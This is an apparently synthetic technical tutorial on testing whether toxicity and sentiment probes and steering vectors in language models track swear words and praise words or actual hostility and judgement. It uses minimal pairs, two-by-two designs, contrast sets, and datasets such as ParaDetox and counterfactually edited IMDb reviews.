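# Testing whether toxicity and sentiment probes respond to words or to meaning: minimal pairs, counterfactual edits and functional tests

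## Background: probes, steering vectors and lexical cues

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a label from the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Suppose a toxicity probe does well on its test data but flags "this cake is damn good" as toxic and fails to flag a courteous sentence arguing that an ethnic group has no right to exist. The probe is probably responding to swear words in both cases. "Damn" is a lexical cue, a word or phrase whose presence predicts the label regardless of what the text says. A probe has a lexical shortcut when it relies on such cues instead of the concept. The concept is the property that the label should record, such as hostility towards a person or group for toxicity, or a favourable judgement for sentiment.

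Researchers use probes because a model can represent a property without expressing it in its output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes abuse. A model may continue the report in neutral language while its activations still carry information about the abusive quotation. Probes can also serve as training signals. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, sampled five replies to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score from a probe. If such a probe relies on toxic words rather than meaning, the training may reward clean vocabulary without reducing hostility.

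### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector without replacing it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

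The attention output brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network inside the layer, transforms the vector further. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is the activation, written h below.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "this cake is damn good", the activation at "damn" can reflect "this cake is" but not "good", so a probe applied there has no access to the word that makes the sentence a compliment. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to take h from. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight. Wehner and Fritz averaged over every token of the model's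 reply.

### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset:

score = w·h + b

The probe predicts the label when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. Probes are often trained with logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, the first rising with swearing and the second with hostility. The probe has weights w = (3, 1) and bias b = −6. If the cake sentence has the activation (3, 0), its score is 3×3 + 1×0 − 6 = 3, a probability of about 0.95, and the probe flags it. If the courteous sentence has the activation (0, 4), its score is 3×0 + 1×4 − 6 = −2, a probability of about 0.12, and the probe does not flag it.

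Real activations are far longer, between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers in the models Tsatsos studied, and no single number has a neat label such as "swearing", but the geometry is the same. As Tsatsos points out, the score depends only on the activation's component along w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change it. The invented model represents the hostility of the courteous sentence quite strongly, with a 4, but the probe gives that number little weight. A lexical shortcut in a probe is therefore evidence about the probe, and the model may still distinguish hostility from swearing.

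### The difference-in-means vector

A simpler way to find a direction is to average the activations of the texts that have a property and subtract the average of the texts that lack it. With P as the set of texts with the property and N as the set without it:

v = (1/|P|) Σ h(x) over x in P − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) used this formula, among others, to look for a single sentiment direction, with positive and negative adjectives as the two sets. For toxicity, *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) subtracts the mean activation on neutral inputs from the mean on toxic inputs at each layer.

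In the invented model, suppose two toxic training texts have the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones have (0, 0) and (0, 2). The toxic mean is (3, 2) and the harmless mean is (0, 1), so v = (3, 1). These are the weights of the probe above, and the offset of −6 puts its threshold halfway between the two means. The toxic texts contain swear words and the harmless ones do not, so v includes that difference as well as the difference in hostility, even though the method does not specifically look for swear words.

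The choice of N therefore matters as much as the choice of P. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) build each vector from stories about a concept and stories about its opposite. They note that pairing the same concept with a different opposite can yield a different direction. For example, a vector built from toxic texts minus encyclopaedia entries would include swearing, informality and much else. Using friendly texts full of swear words as N instead would reduce the swearing component.

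### Steering

Probing leaves the model's computation as it is. Steering changes it by adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

new h = h + αv

A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. A positive α pushes the output towards the property and a negative α pushes it away. Scherbakov and colleagues rescale v to length one, then multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that values of α are roughly comparable across layers and models.

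With α = −1 and v = (3, 1), a text that both swears and attacks moves from (4, 1) to (1, 0), which looks like successful detoxification. The courteous sentence moves from (0, 4) to (−3, 3). Its probe score drops from −2 to −12, but its hostility falls only from 4 to 3. The rest of the change is in the swearing coordinate, which falls from 0 to −3 even though the sentence had no swear words.

### Profanity, toxicity, hate speech and hostile intent

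Whether a probe has made an error depends on what its label should record, and several different properties go by the name of toxicity.

Profanity is vulgar vocabulary. *Why Swear?* (Holgate, Cachola and colleagues, 2018) lists aggression, group identity and informality among the purposes people use it for. Toxicity concerns the manner of a comment. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective scores profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks as separate attributes. Hate speech is abuse of individuals or groups because of protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Hostile intent is the speaker's aim of hurting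 or intimidating someone, which often cannot be determined from the words alone.

The five invented texts below show how far these properties can diverge.

| Text | Profanity | Toxicity | Hate speech | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This cake is damn good" | yes | no | no | no |
| "Happy birthday, you old bastard", to a close friend | yes | depends on context | no | no |
| "Only a fool would vote for her" | no | yes | no | probably |
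| A courteous argument that an ethnic group has no right to exist | no | disputable | yes | yes |
| "It would be a pity if something happened to your shop" | no | disputable | no | yes |

Definitions of neutral and offensive language differ between datasets. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech data for African languages, defines neutral language in tweets as language that "does not contain any bad language". Read literally, this definition means that the cake sentence cannot be neutral, so a probe trained on such labels makes no error when it flags the sentence. *CrowdCounter* (2024) counts profane or rude language as offensive only if it insults a targeted person or group. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that the tweet collection of Davidson and colleagues defines offensive language as speech that uses offensive words, whether or not the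 meaning is offensive. A probe trained on that collection's "offensive" label is therefore trained on something close to a vocabulary test. Annotators labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and 6% hateful.

Definitions of hate speech vary as well. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five aspects a definition has to settle: which groups count as targets, whether the group's social dominance matters, who the perpetrator is, what kind of negative reference to the group qualifies, and what consequences the speech may have.

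A written definition does not guarantee matching labels either. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while the instructions for annotators accepted either condition alone. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, but its influence will continue after that because researchers have used its scores to label and filter data for years. Labels also depend on what annotators can see. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled the same 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding conversation. The share labelled abusive was 18% without the conversation and 10% with it, and tweets containing profanity in particular were more likely to be labelled abusive when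 shown alone.

Some probes get their labels from another classifier. Wehner and Fritz counted a reply as toxic when a text classifier scored it at 0.5 or more. If that classifier gives too much weight to swear words, a probe can reproduce its labels perfectly and so have the same fault.

### Sentiment words and the author's judgement

Sentiment has the same problem in a milder form. Words such as "great", "dull" and "masterpiece" have a positive or negative tone by themselves, but that tone can be the opposite of the judgement the author expresses in the text as a whole, as in "The trailer promised a masterpiece, and I left after an hour." A writer may also report someone else's opinion in order to reject it.

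The unit of labelling differs here too. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, people rated every phrase as well as every sentence. The phrase "great" and the sentence "it was not great" can therefore have different labels that are both correct. In other tasks, each label applies to one named target, so a review can be positive about the food and negative about the service. When a probe is trained on single words or short phrases, tone and judgement agree in most of its training examples.

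### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate word from concept

Researchers usually test a probe by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are texts from the same source that were not used in training. This shows whether the probe has memorised its examples, but not which property of the texts it uses, because in ordinary corpora swear words mostly occur with hostility, and words of praise with favourable judgements.

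In the invented model, the first probe has w = (3, 1) and b = −6. A second probe with w = (1, 3) and b = −6.5 gives hostility three times the weight of swearing. Both classify all four training texts correctly, and would do the same for any number of held-out texts that resembled those four. But they classify the two sentences from the beginning in opposite ways. The second probe gives the cake sentence −3.5 and passes it, and gives the courteous sentence 5.5 and flags it.

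In a more realistic corpus of 1,000 comments, half are toxic, and swear words appear in 450 of the toxic comments and 50 of the harmless ones. A detector that only looks for swear words is right on 900 comments, or 90%. A detector that follows hostility but misjudges one comment in ten is also 90% accurate. Swearing and toxicity fail to match in only 100 comments, and overall accuracy doesn't show how a detector performs on those. Tsatsos describes the same difficulty for probes that detect harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests use visibly different vocabularies in most datasets. On such data, a word counter can perform almost as well as a probe, as Wang and colleagues also found.

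Collecting more data from the same source does not correct an imbalance between a word and a label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of data collection. The model assumes that "amazing" would occur equally often with positive and negative labels in an unbiased sample. A person collecting examples discards each negative text containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining texts with the word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r = 0 and five sixths when r = 0.8. A larger sample makes the estimate of five sixths more precise but does not bring it closer to one half. The held-out data has the same imbalance, so a classifier that relies on the word does well there but fails once the imbalance is gone.

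### A matter of degree

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used metaphorically or sarcastically. On this view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations are not all alike. Suppose that "the pizza was amazing" comes from a collection whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the judgement favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but few would use "amazing" as a complaint. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) shows the same contrast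 in the word weights of a film-review classifier. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" predict a positive review because of what they mean, while "animated" and "spielberg" do so only because of the particular reviews collected. Eisenstein also shows that the strict standard, under which no part of a sentence may predict the label, is hard to meet. Even his toy grammar of three-part sentences meets it only if liking is independent of the dish and exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences use negation. Real text will almost never meet such conditions.

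Eisenstein has the stronger argument about probes. Words are legitimate evidence of meaning, and a sentiment probe that ignored "amazing" would be a poor one. But Gardner and colleagues are right that a test has to break the correlation between words and meaning before it can reveal anything about understanding, even when that correlation is sensible. A probe can respond to both word and concept, so a test should measure how much it responds to each. The second invented probe still scores the cake sentence higher because of "damn", but it gives hostility more weight. A real probe is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can read the two weights from it. Researchers have to infer them from how closely the probe's score follows vocabulary and concept in texts where the two disagree. For a steering vector, they have to measure how much each changes in what the model writes.

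## Deciding what to hold fixed and what to change

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 comments either contained swearing but were not toxic or were toxic but contained no swearing. A test that separates a word detector from a concept detector needs many more texts like these. A designer can plan the test using a two-by-two table, with rows for whether the cue word is present and columns for whether the concept is present.

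### The two-by-two table

For toxicity, take "damn" as the cue word and hostility towards the person addressed as the concept:

| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| With "damn" | "You're not welcome here, and you damn well know it." | "You're always welcome here, and you damn well know it." |
| Without "damn" | "You're not welcome here, and you know it." | "You're always welcome here, and you know it." |

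For sentiment, take "great" as the cue word and a favourable judgement of the film as the concept:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| With "great" | "The film has a great cast and makes full use of it." | "The film has a great cast and makes no use of it." |
| Without "great" | "The film has a large cast and makes full use of it." | "The film has a large cast and makes no use of it." |

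Most ordinary text falls in the top left and bottom right cells, where the word and the concept are both present or both absent. The other two cells contain text with only one of them, which for toxicity means friendly swearing or hostile text without swear words.

A matched-vocabulary pair compares two cells in the same row, where the wording stays nearly the same but the concept changes. The top row exposes false alarms. Both sentences contain "damn" but only one is hostile, and a probe that responds to the word flags both. A matched-meaning pair compares two cells in the same column, where the concept stays the same but the word is removed. The hostile column exposes misses, because a probe that responds to the word doesn't flag the hostile sentence without "damn". The other row and column each contain one of the two sentences that such a probe misclassifies, so they test for the same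 errors again.

A test that fills only one of the difficult cells can measure only one kind of error. Tsatsos ran his probes for harmful requests on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, and the probes wrongly flagged between 29% and 42% of them, depending on the model. Measuring how often the probes miss harmful requests in bland language would require texts from the opposite cell.

The same design works outside natural language. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a small model for Python code, uses "checker prompts" in which a keyword such as "break" occurs only inside a comment, a text string or a longer name such as "breakdown_count". It has 50 of these prompts for each of 58 keywords and functions. A parser can confirm that the programming construct is absent from each prompt. No comparable tool exists for hostility, so people have to check the labels in all four cells.

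### Calculating the word effect and the concept effect

Suppose a designer writes many sets of four sentences like those in the toxicity table, runs a probe on them and averages the scores in each cell:

| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Clean | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The word effect is the average rise in score when the swear word is added, and the concept effect is the average rise when a friendly text becomes hostile:

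word effect = ½ [(2.1 − 0.5) + (1.5 − (−0.1))] = 1.6

concept effect = ½ [(2.1 − 1.5) + (0.5 − (−0.1))] = 0.6

The interaction is the difference between the concept effect among swearing texts and the concept effect among clean ones:

interaction = (2.1 − 1.5) − (0.5 − (−0.1)) = 0

Hostility raises this probe's score by 0.6, but the swear word raises it by 1.6, more than two and a half times as much. The two agreeing cells alone can't show which effect is larger. Their scores differ by 2.1 − (−0.1) = 2.2, which is the sum of the two effects, and a probe with a word effect of 0.6 and a concept effect of 1.6 would produce the same gap. The disagreeing cells give the difference between the effects. Friendly swearing scores 1.5 and clean hostility scores 0.5, so the word effect is larger by 1.0.

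If the probe flags every text that scores above 1.0, and individual scores stay near their cell means, it will flag the texts in both swearing cells and none in the clean cells. It is therefore right in the agreeing cells and wrong in the disagreeing ones. Its accuracy is 90% on the corpus of 1,000 comments, where 90% of items are in the agreeing cells. On a balanced table, with a quarter of the items in each cell, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

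The threshold of 1.0 is reasonable, since it lies exactly halfway between the average scores of the toxic comments (1.94) and the harmless ones (0.06) in the 1,000-comment corpus. Raising it to 1.8 would stop the probe from flagging friendly swearing, but the probe would still miss all the clean hostility. No threshold gets all four cells right, because friendly swearing scores higher than clean hostility.

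A nonzero interaction would mean that the swear word changes the score by different amounts in hostile and friendly texts. If friendly swearing scored 0.3 instead of 1.5, "damn" would add 1.6 to a hostile sentence and only 0.4 to a friendly one, and the interaction would be 1.2. A classifier that adds up one weight per word can't produce this pattern when the same word is added to both sentences. A nonzero interaction is therefore a sign that the activation combines the word with its context, even though the probe is linear.

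A good probe doesn't need a word effect of zero, since "you damn well know it" may sound angrier to readers than "you know it". A designer can ask people to rate the hostility of all four sentences and calculate the same two effects from their ratings. If the word effect is a tenth of the concept effect for people but 2.7 times the concept effect for the probe, the probe relies on the word far more than readers do. Comparing ratios is safer than comparing raw differences because people and probes score on different scales.

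The choice of pairs also determines what a difference-in-means vector contains. Take the invented model from the background section, with one number for swearing and one for hostility, and suppose that the four cells have these activations:

| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Clean | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

Subtracting the clean friendly cell from the hostile swearing cell gives (3, 4), a mixture of both properties. Subtracting within pairs matched on vocabulary gives (0, 4), which is hostility alone. Subtracting within pairs matched on meaning gives (3, 0), which is a swearing vector even if it is labelled as something else. Real activations will not cancel exactly, but a property that both members of every pair share equally contributes little to the difference.

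### Pair accuracy and contrast consistency

Two measures summarise how a probe does on matched-vocabulary pairs. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the hostile member scores higher than the non-hostile one, so it needs no threshold. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the probe classifies every member correctly at one fixed threshold.

The example probe has perfect pair accuracy because it scores the hostile text higher in both pairs, 2.1 to 1.5 in the swearing pair and 0.5 to −0.1 in the clean pair. At the threshold of 1.0, its contrast consistency is zero because it flags both texts in the swearing pair and neither in the clean pair, so it gets one text wrong in each. No single threshold classifies both pairs correctly, since the swearing pair needs one between 1.5 and 2.1 and the clean pair needs one between −0.1 and 0.5.

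Pair accuracy and contrast consistency together show that this probe picks up some hostility, but that its output as a detector depends on the swear word. The probe would seem to detect hostility perfectly if we measured only pair accuracy, and not to detect it at all if we measured only contrast consistency.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) defined contrast consistency and reported it for ten datasets, including one of film reviews. They edited 488 reviews, typically to reverse the sentiment, and tested a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. It classified 93.8% of the original test reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. Its contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8%.

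In nearly all the failed pairs, the classifier seems to have given both reviews the same label, even though the edit had reversed the judgement. If its error rate on the 488 originals was 6.2%, as on the whole test set, then errors on originals and edits add up to 22.0% of the number of pairs. That is almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs that failed, so hardly any pair can have contained two errors. Since the correct labels in each pair are opposites, getting only one wrong means giving both reviews the same label.

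Contrast consistency becomes stricter as sets grow. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both members of a pair right 81% of the time, but all members of a set of five only 59% of the time. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

Neither measure transfers directly to matched-meaning pairs. These pairs have no positive and negative member, so pair accuracy is undefined, and a probe that gives both members the same wrong answer is at least stable. The average score difference within pairs and the share of pairs in which the prediction changes are more useful. For the example probe, the average difference is 1.6 and the prediction changes in every pair.

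### ParaDetox: keeping the content and changing the wording

Detoxification means rewriting a rude text politely. Its datasets consist of ready-made pairs, which makes them attractive for training probes and building vectors. For *ParaDetox*, one of the best-known sets, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and a Jigsaw comment dataset, and asked crowd workers to make each sentence inoffensive while keeping its meaning. Other workers checked whether the two versions meant the same and whether the rewrite was inoffensive. This produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences.

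The pairs are therefore designed to keep the content and vary the wording. Later work defines the task similarly. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) defines it as rewriting a text in a neutral register while keeping as much of the meaningful content as possible, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025) as producing a text that is "non-toxic in style" with similar meaning. In the two-by-two table, such pairs mostly sit in one column, with the rude version of a message above the clean one.

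The corpus labels the two versions in each pair "toxic" and "neutral". In one pair, the original praises a ham sandwich with a swear word and the rewrite drops the swear word. Neither version is hostile to anyone. In another, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes the same question about "this person", which removes the insult but keeps some of the contempt for the person's word. The labels are defensible in both pairs if toxicity means a rude manner. If it means hostility, they mark only a change in vocabulary in the first pair and exaggerate the change in meaning in the second.

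The collection procedure also left few texts whose wording and meaning disagree, with little friendly swearing among the neutral texts and little cleanly worded hostility among the toxic ones. The checking question was "Does this text contain offenses or swear words?", so a friendly rewrite with a swear word would fail. Workers could also decline sentences whose content was offensive, such as the claim that a wiki is a bunch of racists, and Logacheva and colleagues preferred to leave those out.

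Swear words are only part of the difference, though. Deleting or replacing the most common ones accounted for about 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% of the edits to tweets, but only 3% of the edits to Jigsaw comments. These figures come from a short list of common swear words, so changing "moron" to "person" would count as an edit to other wording.

A baseline program that simply deleted rude words gives a better indication of how much such vocabulary matters. The program did badly on fluency and on keeping the meaning, but human assessors judged 78.5% of its outputs non-toxic, close to the 83% for a language model trained on the corpus.

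The workers also made unrequested changes. They corrected typos, capitalization and punctuation, replaced colloquial phrases with formal ones, and sometimes swapped neutral words such as "dead" or "murder" for euphemisms. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 to 10.4 tokens. A probe trained on these pairs could learn rude words, informality, sloppy spelling, length, the avoidance of grim subjects, or any mixture of these, because each helps predict the label.

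Palit and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on ParaDetox, where both texts in a pair have the same topic. As they argue, this keeps the probe from relying on topical keywords, so it cannot learn that, say, comments about politics are toxic. They also conclude that the probe must isolate the intent to harm, but it could instead rely on rude words, which differ within the pairs. Their own analysis traced much of the probe's score to expletives and derogatory terms.

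The corpus is still useful with different labels. Annotators could rate both members of each pair for hostility and keep the pairs in which the rating stays the same. The sandwich pair would then count as a matched-meaning pair in the friendly column, and a probe that scored its two versions far apart would be responding to the words.

### Strict word matching and natural wording

In the strictest matched-vocabulary pair, both texts contain exactly the same words:

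- "You're a damn nuisance, not welcome here."
- "You're welcome here, not a damn nuisance."

A classifier that only counts words must give these two sentences the same score, so any difference in a probe's score has to come from word order. But strict matching produces a second sentence that few people would write. It also makes the sentences end in different words, "here" and "nuisance", so a probe that reads the last token could separate them by that word alone.

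Natural pairs share the cue word and little else. XSTest, the prompt collection on which Tsatsos trained his probes, contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" A probe can't tell which question is harmful from "kill", but it can from "Python" and "person". Tsatsos reduced this problem by grouping each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterparts and testing only on groups that were absent from training, so that learning "Python" from one group would not help a probe in another.

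A designer can also balance the words over the whole dataset instead of within each pair. In the toxicity table, "not" appears only in hostile sentences and "always" only in friendly ones, so a word counter would soon learn the difference. Adding a second set removes this cue:

- "You're always in the way here, and you damn well know it."
- "You're not in the way here, and you damn well know it."

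In this set, the sentence with "always" is hostile and the one with "not" is friendly. If half the sets follow this pattern and half follow the reverse, neither word predicts the label by itself, and every sentence still sounds natural. Word combinations such as "not welcome" still predict it, so the sets also need varied phrases.

Another advantage of these sentences is that they all end in "and you know it" or "and you damn well know it". Activations before the changed word are identical within a row, and the final token is the same in every cell. A probe applied to that token can find a difference only if the model has carried information forward from earlier in the sentence. Averaging over all tokens loses this advantage, because the average includes the activations at the changed words.

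Filters that enforce strict matching can remove too much. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from lists of clue words written by a language model. It starts with 500 pairs of lists for each contrast, and about 165 remain after filtering, which includes checks for the target word and its other forms. For behaviours such as honesty, the study switched off a further check for near-synonyms because it rejected legitimate clues such as "truthful". Banning every word of praise from a sentiment test would cause the same problem, leaving only very unusual reviews.

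### Templates, real text and the number of pairs

Templates are fixed sentences with slots for changing words. They make it easy to fill all four cells, but the word and the concept can still change together. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. Each pair differs only in the word that signals the concept. It therefore compares only the two cells where word and concept agree, and can't separate a vector for happiness from a vector for the word "happy". The changed word also comes last, where a last-token reading would pick it up most directly.

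Repeating one template also adds much less information than the number of pairs suggests. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, using vectors meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, paired each test version with each ordinary-use version to make 36 contrasts, and put the same task texts into all of them.

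He compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two vectors built from the same wording but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. A single task text was enough to reproduce a wording's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

Changing the wording even reversed the result of a comparison between models. When Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use, the correlation between model size and probe score across four sizes of the same model family ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël's probes measured evaluation awareness, not toxicity, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the method of averaging and subtracting is the same. A designer with time for 400 toxicity pairs would learn more from 40 templates with ten pairs each than from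 one template with 400.

The wording of real text varies more, so a test built from it needs more items. When Noël repeated the one-item test on another researcher's collection, whose items differed in surface form, the cosine was only 0.14. Real comments also contain the misspellings, quotations and half-finished thoughts that a probe would have to handle in deployment, but they rarely contain friendly swearing or hostility without swearing. A practical compromise is to start from a real comment and write the other three cells by hand.

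The number of pairs used varies widely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 for each behaviour, all from one shared template. For a test set, the number needed depends on the precision wanted. With n independent pairs and a pair accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.8, the 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points with 100 pairs and ±4 with 400. Pairs from the same template are not independent, so their real uncertainty is larger.

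The work is manageable. In most of the ten datasets of Gardner and colleagues, each edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, writing three new sentences for each of 100 originals, to make 100 complete sets of four, would take 5 to 15 hours, plus time to check the labels.

### When two texts count as minimally different

A minimal edit is a text within a small distance of the original. Gardner and colleagues write this condition as d(x, x′) < ε, where x is the original, x′ the edited version, d a measure of distance and ε the limit. They leave both the distance measure and the choice of edits to expert judgement. This is sensible because replacing "always" with "not" reverses the message by changing one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

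Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human checks of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Logacheva and colleagues searched an existing collection of paraphrases for pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence. They kept only pairs with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.8, because less similar sentences often meant different things and more similar ones were usually both toxic or both neutral. Human checkers approved only 23% of a sample of 6,000 pairs that had passed this filter and a toxicity classifier.

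For a matched-vocabulary pair, the edit should be the shortest natural one that changes the concept label while keeping the topic, the person addressed and the cue word the same. Readers who do not know the intended labels should agree on both labels. For a matched-meaning pair, the edit should change only the cue word and whatever grammar requires, and readers should give both versions the same concept label. If readers disagree, the pair is a poor test item, even if the edit changed very few words.

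Checking the whole dataset matters because small side effects can all point the same way. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes estimating concept directions from minimal pairs, on the assumption that incidental changes average out over many pairs. Changes in length would average out if some edits lengthened the text and others shortened it, but in ParaDetox the neutral versions are 1.7 tokens shorter on average, so averaging doesn't remove the difference.

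Sood therefore recommends measuring how length, sentiment, topic and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) change within each pair, and checking whether those changes correlate with the estimated direction. He also suggests estimating the direction separately for each template or domain, since large differences would show that the direction depends on context. For a toxicity dataset, the measurements should include spelling, punctuation and formality, which the ParaDetox workers changed without being told to.

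## Writing counterfactual edits and contrast sets

Most published pairs of opposite-label texts began as one labelled text that somebody changed just enough to reverse the label. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) combines such edits with the originals, mainly to train classifiers. A contrast set groups a test item with its edits and is for testing only. Under the usual instructions for both, editors must change as little as possible but don't have to keep the cue word, so many of the resulting pairs cannot distinguish a word detector from a concept detector.

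### Crowd-edited film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted to stop sentiment classifiers from relying on irrelevant words such as "horror". In a collection where horror films mostly get poor reviews, the word predicts a negative label. If editors reverse the verdict of every review but leave "horror" in place, the word occurs equally often with both labels across the original and edited reviews, so it no longer predicts either label.

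They started with IMDb's 50,000 film reviews, removed the longest fifth, and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. The editors came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They had to live in the United States and to have completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. An edit took about five minutes in pilot tests and paid $0.65, or roughly $7.80 an hour.

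Over four weeks the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. For 60 reviews they approved neither worker's edit. For each of the other 2,440 they randomly chose one approved edit to keep. They then split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Two workers given the same review and instructions usually changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. A review can therefore be edited in many small ways, and an editor's habits influence which edit enters the dataset.

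The researchers then trained the text classifiers common at the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of them on the 488 original test reviews and the 488 revised ones. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose only inputs are TF-IDF weights, which are word counts adjusted for how common each word is. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes the words in sequence, both forwards and backwards.

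| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| About 3,400, half original and half revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
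| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| About 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. Doubling the number of originals raised its score on revised reviews by only 3.3 points, while adding the same number of revised reviews raised it by 36.3. The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of about 3,400 reviews, one containing only originals and the other combining originals with revisions. Compared with the originals-only set, the combined set lowered scores on original reviews by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, and raised scores on revised reviews by 33.0 and 9.0 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's smaller drop on revised reviews may come from its earlier training on much more text.

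They also tested how well the unedited words alone could predict sentiment. They deleted every edited passage from the original training reviews, which left text compatible with either label, and trained the classifiers on the remainder. The SVM and the Bi-LSTM still reached 57.8% and 60.2% accuracy on intact original reviews, though BERT fell to 49.2%. The linear models had given large weights to words such as "romantic" and "life" on the positive side and "horror" and "script" on the negative side. Training on the combined data removed these associations. On Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts, training on the combined data also gave better results than training on an equal number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons.

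Vocabulary still predicts the label in this data, which is a problem for anyone using it to test a probe. The SVM sees only words, yet it learned to label most of the original reviews and 87.3% of the revised ones correctly. The edits neutralised "horror", but not "great" or "bad". When workers made negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and those they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best".

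### Expert edits around a pivot

Gardner and colleagues edited test items to fill what they call systematic gaps in a dataset. A toxicity dataset, for example, might have too few hostile texts without profanity. Filling every gap would take an impractical number of texts, so they chose individual test items, called pivots, and wrote new items close to each one.

A pivot's local decision boundary consists of all the texts within a small distance of it, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is a sample of these texts, usually ones whose correct label differs from the pivot's. Adversarial examples, however, change a classifier's answer while the correct label stays the same.

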